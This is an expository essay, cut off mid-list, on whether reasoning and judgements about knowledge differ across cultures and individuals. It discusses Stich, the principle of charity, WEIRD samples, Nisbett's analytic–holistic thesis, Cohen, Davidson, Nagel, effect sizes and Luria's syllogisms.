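# Evidence for cultural and individual differences in reasoning and in judgements about knowledge

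## What is compared when people's reasoning is compared

Researchers who study cultural and individual differences in reasoning ask whether people everywhere draw conclusions, weigh evidence and make choices in the same way, and whether they agree about what it takes to know something. Psychologists run most of the experiments. The results matter to philosophers because several of their arguments about rationality and knowledge assume that people are much alike.

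For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that every normal human being has the same procedures for attention, memory, learning and inference, and that only the material these procedures work on (theories, beliefs, values) varies from place to place. Nisbett and Norenzayan (2002) describe this standard picture in *Culture and Cognition* and reject it. In their view, cultures differ markedly in the procedures that people typically use for a given problem. Few psychologists were in a position to notice if the standard picture was wrong, because most participants in their studies came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Kelly and De Block (2022), in *Culture and Cognitive Science*, recount how a landmark paper pointed this out in 2010. Such people are unusual by historical standards, yet researchers treated them as representative of the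 species.

### Normative models and biases

Judging a piece of reasoning to be bad requires a standard of good reasoning, called a normative model. Logic is the normative model for deductions, probability theory for judgements under uncertainty, and expected utility theory for choices. Under expected utility theory, a person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. A bias is a systematic departure from a normative model, meaning that people's answers or choices lean in one direction instead of erring at random. Bias susceptibility is how strongly a person shows a bias compared with other people.

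The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is E and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 5. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only five of 128 university students solved a version with circles in place of letters and numbers, and that the wrong answers clustered on two choices. But when the rule concerned envelopes ("if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it"), 22 of 24 people succeeded. The logic is the same in both versions, so failure with the circles does not show that someone cannot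 reason about "if".

Another of Stich's examples comes from probability. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches and asked how likely the person described was to belong to some group. When a sketch suggested a probable Republican and an improbable lawyer, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer", which cannot be right because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

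### The principle of charity

But the experimenter may have misunderstood the subjects. The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that make the other person largely rational and right. It began as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's maxim that translators should suspect their translation if a foreign speaker seems to assert something glaringly false. Donald Davidson later made it a condition of understanding anyone at all. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains why one might think so. Nobody can believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer without also believing many related things, such as that guns fire bullets, drawers open and desks are solid. A belief depends on others that cohere with it, and without enough of that coherence there is no belief to ascribe.

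Critics object that this makes it true by definition that people are rational. If we can't ascribe any belief to a person without finding them rational, then whatever the students do with the cards, a charitable interpreter can reply that the experimenter got their beliefs wrong. No experiment could count against the claim. Stich found an extreme version of this view in the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whose account a creature that infers irrationally has no beliefs, and so does not really infer. Stich replied that we have no trouble describing people who make mistakes we can imagine making ourselves.

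How much the objection damages charity depends on how strict the principle is. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five degrees:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour that interpretation at the outset.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they violate the standard.
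4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett defend the third. The objection is fatal to the fifth and hardly touches the third, which leaves the matter to evidence.

Ludwig argues that experiments can show at most that most people fall short of some standard, because even to spot a mistake on the selection task we must already see the students as following instructions and trying to answer. That seems correct, but it makes "largely rational" so broad that it implies nothing about how many of 128 students will pick the right cards, or whether students in Seoul and Chicago will pick the same ones.

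Charity is still useful as a habit of checking construal, that is, how a participant understands the question, which may differ from what the experimenter meant. Ludwig gives the example of a card shark who remarks that if a card has a certain mark on the back, it is an ace. Listeners naturally take him to mean that all aces have the mark. Students who read the vowel rule as applying in both directions have a good reason to turn over the 5. But this explains only part of the result, since on that reading they should turn over all four cards. Ludwig has to add inattention to explain why so many leave out the 4.

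Evidence of diversity is relevant to the dispute because strict charity rules out some findings in advance. An anthropologist who followed the fifth rule could never report that a people reasons illogically by her own standards, because every such report would count as a bad translation. Thagard and Nisbett therefore cite cases from the field. The Nuer of East Africa affirm that swamp light is spirit and deny that spirit is swamp light. This is a contradiction if "is" means identity, but not if it works as it does in "a dog is an animal", and Quine would tell the translator to look for that kind of reading. The Berbers of central Morocco believe that God selects the holders of a certain religious status, but the surrounding tribesmen actually select them. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner held that this incoherence serves a social purpose, but a belief can be false and useful without being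 contradictory. Both cases depend heavily on the interpreter, and a better test is a controlled comparison that gives two groups the same task and includes some check on how they understand it.

### Beliefs, procedures and standards

People who "think differently" can differ in their beliefs, their procedures or the standards by which they judge reasoning. Suppose two people hear that a sick neighbour drank a herbal tea and recovered. They differ in belief if they draw different conclusions because only one of them already thought herbs were potent. They differ in procedure if one asks how many patients recover without the tea, while the other asks what else was going on in the neighbour's life that month. They differ in standards if both conclude, on the word of a respected elder, that the tea works, but one says "we know it works" where the other would say only "we think so".

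In *Cognitive pluralism*, Stich distinguishes the last two and also asks whether several very different ways of reasoning might be equally good, which no survey can settle. He would not count it as deep diversity if people differed only in speed, cleverness and which strategy they try first, since that is compatible with the view that all people use more or less the same cognitive processes.

That concession matters for the idea of a reasoning style, a habitual preference for some ways of reasoning over others that the person could also use. Analytic reasoning separates an object from its setting, sorts it by category and applies rules. Holistic reasoning attends to the setting, to relations and to similarity, and tolerates apparent contradiction. Psychologists have associated the analytic style with Westerners and the holistic style with East Asians. Even if they are right, the two groups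 may differ only in which way of reasoning they try first, and by Stich's own test they would then share the same underlying processes.

Researchers study standards mostly through epistemic intuitions. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001) defines these as spontaneous judgements about the epistemic properties of a specific case, such as whether someone in a story knows something or is justified in believing it. The person judging may not be able to give a good justification. *Epistemic Intuitions* (2007) compares the experience to simple perception, because in a clear case people reach a verdict without feeling that they are calculating.

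Many of the experiments use Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. In these stories, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, a woman glances at a usually reliable clock and concludes that it is three o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The Gettier intuition is the judgement that she does not know the time. If people everywhere share this intuition, that supports core folk epistemology, the hypothesis that all cultures share some basic ways of thinking about knowledge.

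### Working out what people want

Much the same problem of interpretation arises with desires. Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose, say or do, but different desires can lead to the same behaviour. A gym member who goes once a week may want to exercise only once a week, or she may want to go three times and give in to the temptation to stay at home on two of those evenings.

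To infer what people want from a record of what they do, an observer needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how wants and beliefs turn into choices, errors included. If the model leaves no room for lapses, the observer must take a skipped exercise session as a sign of a weak wish to be fit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes the general problem, in which an observer sees a person repeatedly miss a preferred option because of bias and concludes that the person never preferred it. More observation doesn't solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how their wants turn into action.

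Real gym members resemble the woman with the sofa. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) analysed the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Those on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual visits averaged 4.17. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency. An economist who saw only the contracts, and assumed that people forecast their own behaviour correctly, would have concluded that monthly members came at least twice a week.

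Other models allow for other failings. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational-looking behaviour by imperfect memory, and an observer using that model might conclude that our gym member forgot. Each model is a form of charity in interpretation, made precise enough to calculate with. If people err in different ways, an observer who applies the same model to every member will misinterpret some of them.

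### How large is a difference between groups?

Suppose two groups take a reasoning test, their scores form bell curves of equal width, and their averages are half a standard deviation apart. (The standard deviation measures spread; about two thirds of the scores in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Psychologists write this difference as *d* = 0.5 and conventionally call it a medium effect.

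*Otras formas de entender la d de Cohen* (Ventura-León, 2018) gives formulas that convert Cohen's *d* into quantities that are easier to picture. Here, Φ(*x*) means the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average.

| Question | Formula | At *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the higher group lies above the lower group's average? | Φ(*d*) | about 69% |
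| How much do the two curves overlap? | 2Φ(−*d*/2) | about 80% |
| How often does a random member of the higher group beat a random member of the lower? | Φ(*d*/√2) | about 64% |

With no difference between the groups, the figures would be 50%, 100% and 50%. So group membership is a poor guide to any one person's score. If the groups are equally large, the gap between them accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, and the rest is variation within each group. The same gap looks bigger at the extremes, where scores two or more standard deviations above the lower group's average are nearly three times as common in the higher group.

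Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, found almost exactly this pattern in survey data on trust in science. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did (*d* = 0.51), and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in ten thousand surveys. Yet the two groups' responses overlapped by 80%. Such a small probability means that a difference is probably real, but with about three thousand respondents, even a modest difference will produce a probability that small.

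### Power and replication

Small samples cause the opposite problem. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. If researchers tested 20 people from each group in the bell-curve example, and counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, their power would be about one in three. About two in three such studies would therefore miss the difference. To reach the customary 80% power, they would need about 64 people in each group, or nearly 400 if the difference were *d* = 0.2.

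A null result, meaning a failure to find a significant difference, is therefore weak evidence that two groups are alike when the sample is small. With 20 people a side, even an observed difference of exactly zero is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.6 in either direction. With 400 a side, that limit falls to about 0.14. Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the true difference. In the study with 20 a side, a difference must exceed roughly 0.64 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true value of 0.5. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will overestimate how far apart the groups are.

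The usual remedy is to repeat the study. A direct replication repeats the original procedure and materials as closely as possible with new people, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with different materials or a different measure. Giving the circle cards to another 128 students would be a direct replication, and giving them the envelopes would be a conceptual one. The two can give different results. People did well on the envelopes, but this doesn't cast doubt on the finding that they do badly on the circles. A failed direct replication with high power gives good reason to doubt the original finding, whereas a conceptual replication may fail because of the new materials. The distinction is less clear across languages, because researchers have to translate the questions. Large samples also don't help much if, as Kelly and De Block note, the participants all come from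 WEIRD societies.

### Three views

One view is that culture shapes the procedures people use to reason, and that differences between groups' results reflect this. A rival view is that all people share one reasoning competence, and that results differ because groups interpret the tasks differently or bring different habits and knowledge to them. A third view is that the important differences are between individuals, so variation within each group matters more than the difference between groups.

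## The case that peoples reason in different ways

Stephen Stich put forward the boldest version of the view that culture shapes reasoning. He argued in the 1980s that two peoples might reason so differently that neither could show that the other was reasoning badly. Psychologists later offered a theory of how such differences could arise, and complained that their discipline had hardly looked for them.

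### Stich's argument

Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, begins with an analogy to language. Genes help to explain why human brains can speak English, but a child who grows up speaking English would have spoken Korean if raised in Seoul. People may acquire their ways of forming and revising beliefs similarly, in which case those ways might differ "quite radically" between cultures. Or reasoning may be more like digestion, with surroundings making little difference to it. Stich thought a mixture most plausible, with some processes common to all normal humans and others culturally inherited, but he admitted that the evidence was fragmentary and hard to interpret.

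Nobody needs to know whether English is better than Korean, because the language to speak is the one your neighbours understand. Most of us don't feel that way about reasoning. If we learned that another people forms beliefs very differently, we would want to know whether they or we had it right. Stich argues that the usual philosophical method can't tell us:

1. People could form and revise beliefs by procedures very unlike ours.
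2. They could also have their own standards for judging reasoning, which approve their procedures just as ours approve ours.
3. We have no reason to think our standards better than theirs.
4. So the approval of our own standards is no reason to prefer our procedures.

The usual method was to analyse the everyday concept of justification and then check whether our ways of reasoning satisfy it. Stich thinks learning that they do is about as interesting as learning that they agree with an ancient text.

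For the second premise he offers tentative evidence from West Africa. The philosophers Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo studied how the Yoruba talk about belief. Dictionaries translate *mo* as "knowledge" and *gbagbo* as "belief", but Hallen and Sodipo think this is a mistake, because *mo* covers only what a person has witnessed. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would be *gbagbo*, since people get it by inference or from others. On this account the Yoruba do not distinguish knowledge from mere true belief, and so have no use for the notion of justification that marks the difference. That would be a real difference in standards, but it is a conclusion about translation. English speakers also understand the difference between seeing something and hearing about it, even though they have no pair of everyday words that divides beliefs in this way.

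Bad reasoning can meet people's own standards. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that rules of inference are justified once we have adjusted them and our particular inferences until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. Stich's counterexample is the gambler's fallacy, the idea that the longer a face of a die has failed to come up, the more likely it becomes. He thinks many people reason this way and would still accept the principle if someone spelled it out for them. Henry Coppée endorsed it in an 1874 logic textbook. Coppée's rule and his inferences agreed, but anyone who bet at the odds they imply would lose money.

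The dice also show a limit to the argument, because the losses do favour our view of dice over Coppée's. Stich accepts this, and allows that we can judge ways of reasoning, and the standards used to approve them, by whether they help people to be happy, to predict and control nature, to have children or to believe what is true. If two peoples both want to predict floods, they can compare their records. Discussion ends only when each side values its own standards for their own sake. So the third premise is best understood narrowly, as denying that an appeal to what *we* call justified or rational is neutral, while allowing that an appeal to a goal both peoples share may be.

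Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, went further and gave up truth as a goal. In a summary of the book, Stich (1991) imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we end up with more true beliefs. He thinks most of us would not find this especially tempting once we saw how arbitrary our notion of truth is. Take the belief that Thales drank water. We count it as true if Thales drank H₂O. We could have had a different notion, TRUE*, on which the belief would also be correct if he drank some other substance, XYZ. Stich holds that we inherited our notion largely by historical accident and that some alternative would probably serve us better. Miriam Solomon, reviewing the book, thought this sounded like sour grapes, because Stich accepts that people do not regularly reach the truth and then decides that it was not worth reaching. A more direct difficulty is that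 it is hard to choose among the genie's offers without caring whether what the genie says about them is true. The argument about standards does not depend on giving up truth as a goal and is stronger without that step.

### Why charity would rule these people out

The strictest principle of charity would rule out the people Stich imagines, because any report of them would count as a mistranslation. Thagard and Nisbett object that such strong principles make it harder to understand and improve human behaviour.

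Stich had earlier answered strict charity by saying that we can describe mistakes we can imagine making. This answer creates a problem for his own argument, because people who reasoned in a thoroughly alien way would make mistakes we cannot imagine making. In 1988 he avoids the problem by using a broader term, "cognitive state", which covers beliefs and any other states that store information about the world in a belief-like way. A charitable philosopher may then keep the word "belief" for people like us. People who reasoned in an alien way would still store and update information somehow, and we could still ask whether their way is better than ours.

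Some philosophers think evolution makes widespread irrationality impossible because natural selection favours ways of reasoning that usually lead to true beliefs. Stich answers with experiments by the psychologist John Garcia, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. The food had not made these rats ill, and Stich suspects that rats in the wild are usually wrong too, since most of their illnesses probably have other causes. Selection could still favour the habit if avoiding a harmless food does a rat little harm and eating a poisonous one kills it. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution guarantees accuracy, but it doesn't support the claim that peoples reason in different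 ways, because the rats all made the same mistake.

### From imaginary people to real ones

Critics also objected that Stich's people were philosophical fictions. They argued that such a people might be logically possible but psychologically impossible, in which case a theory of knowledge could ignore them. Weinberg and colleagues were not convinced, but for the sake of argument they granted that standards based on the judgements of actual people might deserve more weight than standards based on the judgements of merely possible people. This concession would help the critics only as long as nobody found such a people.

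Richard Nisbett's research group had reported large differences between East Asians and Westerners in attention, memory, categorisation and the revision of beliefs. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that there are people whose ways of forming beliefs differ greatly from ours, and that "there are over a billion of them". Stich's jaw had dropped when he heard of Nisbett's work, according to Winther's (2013) review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2*.

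The reply is too hasty. A difference between the averages of two samples, most of them students, does not show that a billion people reason in the way the average suggests. Stich's argument also requires people to differ in both their procedures and the standards by which they approve those procedures, and Nisbett's group had studied only the procedures. The best evidence on standards that Weinberg and colleagues could cite came from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose team told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. Participants of low social status tended to call the acts seriously wrong and those of high status did not, and in most cases status made more difference than country. But these were moral judgements, and neither Haidt nor Nisbett had asked whether groups differ in what they count as knowledge. The three philosophers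 therefore ran their own survey, and their case for real differences in standards depends heavily on it.

Weinberg and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop treating their own intuitions as a guide to how everyone ought to reason. They reject the alternative conclusion, that each group should follow its own standards. They call that result preposterous because, given their findings, the right way to form beliefs would then be different for rich and poor. Their own conclusion follows only if the differences are real.

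### How social life might shape reasoning

In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) propose that such differences come from how a society is organised. On their account, social organisation affects what people pay attention to, which in turn affects their beliefs about what the world is like and what causes what. Those beliefs affect their sense of what is worth knowing and how to find it out, and this favours some ways of reasoning over others.

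Their model cases are ancient China and ancient Greece, which they chose because the two civilisations were far apart and probably influenced each other very little. On their account, a person in China had obligations to parents, older brothers, friends and the emperor, so he had to pay attention to other people and learned to notice the whole scene. Because so much in his life depended on relationships, he came to expect that events in nature depended on them too. He therefore understood a thing by seeing how it fitted with its surroundings, and he became practised at noticing connections and explaining events by their setting.

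An Athenian had fewer such ties and more freedom to pursue his own goals. He could concentrate on an object and what he wanted to do with it, so its properties stood out. He came to think that an object's behaviour depends on what kind of thing it is. To understand something, he would consider it apart from its setting, put it in a category and look for the rule that governs the category. So Aristotle said that a stone falls because it has "gravity" and that wood floats because it has "levity". Chinese thinkers, who were used to looking for influences from the surroundings, knew about magnetism and correctly explained the tides.

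Social life can also influence reasoning more directly, through the way people deal with disagreement. Ordinary Greeks argued in the marketplace and the assembly and could challenge even a king. People who argue constantly have a use for rules of debate, including the rule that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. In China, contradicting a man risked making an enemy of him, and being involved in a lawsuit was shameful, so it made more sense to look for a middle way in which both sides were partly right. This account has slight historical support, because China's one brief period of formal logic, from the late fourth to the late third century BC, fell within the few centuries when Chinese philosophers debated.

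Two civilisations are still weak evidence for a causal theory, since Greece and China differed in many other ways. More cases, such as India, would help. India had a strong logical tradition, so the theory should predict that Indian society honoured debate. Nisbett and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows exactly how each link works, and that each element of the system influences the others. If habits of thought also sustain the social order, historical evidence alone will not show which came first.

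But the theory does make predictions about people alive today. East Asians should pay more attention to backgrounds than Americans do, explain events more by circumstances and be more willing to reconcile apparent contradictions. Americans should be more prone to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation, and should more often imagine that they control events when they do not. East Asians should be more prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was inevitable, because they can easily find some explanation for any outcome in a complicated situation.

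Even if such predictions come true, culture may not be the cause. Kelly and De Block point out that many researchers argue for cultural influence by eliminating the alternatives. Biologists have found only minor and superficial differences between human populations, which makes genetic explanations implausible. It is harder to rule out that people in different physical environments learn by trial and error what works where they live, without much help from tradition.

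### Who takes part in psychology experiments

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) point out that researchers who generalise from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) participants to everyone assume either that human populations vary little or that WEIRD people are as typical of the species as anyone else. They reviewed comparisons from across the behavioural sciences and rejected both assumptions, because results vary substantially between populations and WEIRD people are often at the extreme end of the range.

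The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett counted the samples in leading psychology journals and found that 96% of participants came from countries with 12% of the world's population. This figure spread the furthest, reaching blog posts such as Little Green Footballs' *Why Americans Are the Weirdest People in the World*. At that rate, a person in one of those countries was about 175 times as likely to take part in a study as a person anywhere else. In counts published in 2017 and 2018, over 90% of participants in experiments still came from the United States (about 70%), Canada and a few Western European countries. Between 5% and 8% came from the rest of the world, where about 87% of people live.

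These numbers show that psychologists know little about how most people reason, but not that most people reason differently. The argument for a difference relies on the comparisons between societies. In one of the more striking comparisons, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues reported in 2016 that some small-scale societies give little weight to whether a wrongdoer acted on purpose, while WEIRD societies give it the most. This finding also concerns moral judgement, so it is weak evidence about how people draw inferences.

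The contrast between East Asians and Westerners fits the sampling argument less well than one might expect. Japan and South Korea are educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, so comparing their students with American students changes little except whether the students are Western. Kelly and De Block mention a related worry, that the acronym "WEIRD" encourages people to divide the world in two. An engineer in Osaka and a forager in the Amazon both count as "non-WEIRD".

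### How deep the differences would have to go

Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine had already worked out a more careful way to describe such differences in *Psychological Universals* (2005). They compare ways of thinking to tools and distinguish four levels of universality. The table applies these levels to the herbal tea case, where the tool is comparing patients who took a remedy with patients who did not.

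| Level | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Not universal | Some peoples lack the tool | One people never makes comparisons of this kind about anything |
| Existential universal | All peoples have the tool but may use it for different purposes | One people compares patients; another compares fields sown with different seed, but never patients |
| Functional universal | All peoples use the tool for the same purpose, but some more readily | Both compare patients, but one of them usually needs a hint |
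| Accessibility universal | All peoples use the tool for the same purpose and equally readily | Both compare patients equally often without a hint |

Norenzayan and Heine give the mental abacus as an example of a tool that some peoples lack. Practised abacus users can calculate on an imagined abacus, which people who have never learned to use an abacus cannot do.

The sampling argument requires the smallest difference between peoples. If people everywhere had the same mental tools and used them for the same purposes, but some peoples used a given tool more readily, an average score from American students would still be a poor estimate for everyone else. Henrich and colleagues therefore need to show only that many ways of thinking are not equally accessible to all.

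It is less clear whether Nisbett and colleagues need peoples to have different tools for reasoning or only different habits in using them. They write that people's ideas about knowledge affect the "development and application" of ways of reasoning. A difference in application may only be a difference in habit, but if a way of reasoning never develops, people lack the tool. Nisbett and colleagues also describe some differences as qualitative, which suggests at least that peoples use different tools for the same problem. Yet part of their evidence that reasoning is malleable is that people can learn statistical and logical rules, sometimes from brief instruction in a laboratory. If brief instruction is enough, people who don't use these rules were already close to having them. This favours the more modest reading, that most of the differences are in habit.

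Weinberg and colleagues' argument requires differences in judgement that persist when people reconsider. If one group notices less readily that a character's belief is true by luck, the two groups will give different answers at first but may agree after a hint. It would then be misleading to say that they have different standards of knowledge.

Stich's argument needs the greatest difference between peoples. His comparison with language suggests that a people might lack our ways of reasoning, and our standards for judging them, just as someone who has never learned Korean cannot speak it. If two peoples have all the same ways of reasoning and differ only in which they try first, each can try the other's approach and see how well it works. They would still have to decide which habits to encourage, but schools already face that kind of decision when they consider whether to teach statistics.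 A charitable interpreter also has no reason to deny a difference in habit, since people can differ in that way and all be largely rational.

Experiments can establish a difference in habit much more easily than a missing capacity. If two groups understand a task in the same way and their average scores really differ, that shows only that one group uses the relevant way of reasoning more readily than the other. To show that one group lacks the capacity, researchers would have to find that its members still fail when the materials are familiar and someone gives them a hint. The envelope version of the selection task showed that a first failure is poor evidence of a missing capacity.

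## The case that people share one reasoning competence

Those who believe in a single human reasoning competence think that most reported differences between peoples are differences in performance. Competence is what a person can do under good conditions, and performance is what she does on a particular occasion. When a tired English speaker says "the keys is on the table", we blame the tiredness and don't conclude that she has lost her grammar. Likewise, people who fail a reasoning task at first but succeed after a hint had the capacity all along.

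People could share a poor reasoning competence. *Reason and Rationality* describes a pessimistic interpretation of the experiments on bias, according to which ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on rules of thumb that lead to errors. That could be equally true in Seoul and Chicago. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that ordinary competence must be good, and he seems to have assumed that everyone has the same one.

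### Cohen's argument

Cohen asked how anyone could justify a norm of reasoning. As Stich presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence for a norm consists of people's intuitions about particular inferences, meaning their immediate and untutored inclinations to judge them right or wrong.
2. The correct normative model is the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions.
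3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence also looks for the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions.
4. The two sets of principles are therefore the same, and ordinary people's competence cannot be at fault.

A few intuitions may not fit, just as real gases depart a little from the ideal gas laws. Cohen also accepted that people often reason badly. He attributed their errors to performance problems, such as lapses of memory or attention. He also thought psychologists sometimes saw a fallacy where there was none because they applied the wrong norm.

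The argument is strongest as a challenge, because it is hard to say what the laws of probability rest on if not what people find compelling when they think about particular cases. Someone who rates "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer" can see the mistake when a friend points it out, so it looks like a slip by someone who is able to reason correctly.

Other errors look less like slips of memory or attention. In the circle version of the selection task, Wason and Johnson-Laird uncovered a card that many students had not asked to see, and what was under the mask made the rule false. Many of the students agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the card they first chose. In another experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross and Mark Lepper and their colleagues gave people invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. They then explained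 that the scores were invented, and showed people the instruction sheet that had assigned them to succeed or fail. Those given high scores still rated their ability well above average.

A bigger gap in the argument, for the question of diversity, is that Cohen treats people's intuitions as a single body of evidence. Stich points out that nobody does this with grammar, because a French speaker and a Korean speaker have very different linguistic competences. He found only one reason in Cohen for expecting reasoning to be more uniform, a brief suggestion that the competence may be innate. If intuitions differ between groups, the same four steps produce a different normative model for each group, and each group's competence is faultless by its own model.

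Cohen could then say that each model is right for the people it describes, or that the majority's model is right for everyone. Stich rejects both answers. Most people probably overlook regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one, and if so, they infer badly. Stich and Nisbett had proposed judging reasoning by the principles that experts accept after reflection, but Coppée's textbook suggests that the experts of 1874 would not have been a reliable guide either.

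Cohen's argument therefore assumes that people share a competence and offers almost no evidence that they do.

### How much disagreement Davidson allows

Davidson argues that people can disagree about something only if they agree about a great deal else. In a passage that Stich quotes, he says that if I am right to attribute a particular belief to you, "you must have a pattern of beliefs much like mine". Suppose a traveller thinks that a villager disagrees with her about the colour of bears. If the villager also insists that bears grow in rows and taste good in soup, she should conclude that the word she took to mean "bear" means something else, and that they don't disagree about bears.

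Davidson went further and argued that most of our beliefs must be true. He reasoned that an all-knowing interpreter, whose beliefs are all true, could understand us only by sharing most of our beliefs. Stich replies that this begs the question, since the interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were already true. The reply seems right, but it doesn't remove the limit on disagreement, because the traveller and the villager must still resemble each other for one to understand the other, whether or not their beliefs are true.

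This limit permits a lot of diversity because it applies to everything a person believes, whereas experimenters ask about a handful of problems, which they often choose because they expect people to disagree. The traveller and the villager could disagree about every Gettier case in print and still agree about bears, snow, cotton, cousins and much else. Most measured differences between groups are far smaller than such a complete disagreement, since even a medium effect leaves the groups' scores mostly overlapping.

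Davidson's limit easily allows for the measured differences, so it gives us no reason to expect groups to agree in an experiment. It rules out only people as alien as those Stich imagined, and perhaps not all of them, because two people could reach much the same beliefs by different procedures.

### Judging what other people know

Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, gives a better reason to expect agreement, at least about knowledge. Everyone who deals with other people has to keep track of what they think, want and know, an ability psychologists call mindreading. Nagel argues that people in all cultures have this ability, and that we use it when we judge whether a character in a philosopher's story knows something.

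Much of the evidence comes from children. In the false belief task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and someone moves it to a drawer while he is out. Children pass if they say that Maxi will look in the cupboard. The psychologist Tara Callaghan and her colleagues used versions of this task in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and in all five countries children began to pass between the ages of three and five. Children can say at an even younger age whether Maxi *knows* where the chocolate is. Children who speak English, Mandarin or Cantonese also use the word for "know" earlier than the word for "think". All the languages in the World Loanword Database, which covers every inhabited continent, have basic verbs for knowing and thinking. Nagel admits that it is controversial whether the verbs for "know" are exact equivalents, and Hallen and Sodipo's account of Yoruba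 would be one reason to doubt that they are.

Stich (2013), in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. (Nagel saw the reply before it was printed and answered it in her 2012 paper.) His main objection is that "universal" can mean either that everyone has a capacity or that it works the same way in everyone. All peoples have language, but they have different intuitions about which sentences are grammatical. All peoples can compare lengths by eye, but a 1966 study of 16 cultures found that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, affected Americans most and did not affect adult San foragers in the Kalahari. Nagel's argument requires people everywhere to read minds in the same way, and Stich says that the psychologists she relies on do not believe this about adults. Callaghan and her colleagues,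 for example, describe their findings as a common starting point that cultures develop differently.

The part of mindreading that all adults share may also be too simple to matter here. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee was more likely to go for hidden food if a dominant rival had not seen where it was, or if the experimenters had swapped a rival that had seen it for another dominant chimpanzee that had not. The psychologist Ian Apperly thinks that humans may share this simple way of tracking what others have seen, but it could not handle a Gettier case. He also thinks that adults do most of their mindreading with learned knowledge of how people usually behave, including social norms, and some of that knowledge is local.

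Nagel answers that she never denied variation. Later research suggests that the San do see the illusion, though less strongly than others, and nobody thinks this difference makes eyesight useless as evidence. A Tagalog speaker has no intuitions about English sentences, so he does not disagree with an English speaker about them. Nagel also cites a study in which Chinese participants were quicker and more accurate than Americans at allowing for what a partner could not see. The researchers, Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar, concluded that culture affected how people used this ability, not whether they had it. Even in the survey by Weinberg and colleagues, Nagel counts majorities on the same side in seven of eleven comparisons between groups, and on opposite sides in only two.

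Both of those, however, concerned a Gettier case, and the exchange leaves the matter unsettled for such cases. Nagel counts an intuition as evidence if it is more likely to be right than wrong. People's intuitions could meet that standard overall if everyone agreed about Maxi and thousands of other ordinary cases, even if cultures were deeply divided about Gettier cases such as the stopped clock. But philosophers rely on intuitions mostly in the difficult cases. Nagel mentions that philosophers in the Indo-Tibetan tradition were discussing cases like Gettier's by the eighth century and agreed that the person in them lacks knowledge. That agreement is striking, but they were trained scholars, and other people in their societies may have thought otherwise.

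### Luria's syllogisms

Two people can also give different answers without disagreeing. Nagel says that if they understood a story differently, each may be right about the story as they understood it. Later researchers reworded the syllogisms that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave to Central Asian villagers in the early 1930s, which makes the syllogisms a good test of this idea.

As Luria, in *The Making of Mind*, recalls, he chose Uzbekistan and Kirghizia because the state was collectivising the farms and opening schools there, and he expected people's thinking to change with their way of life. He compared five groups:

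- illiterate women in remote villages
- illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves
- women taking short courses in kindergarten teaching
- collective-farm workers with a little schooling
- women who had entered a teachers' school after two or three years of study

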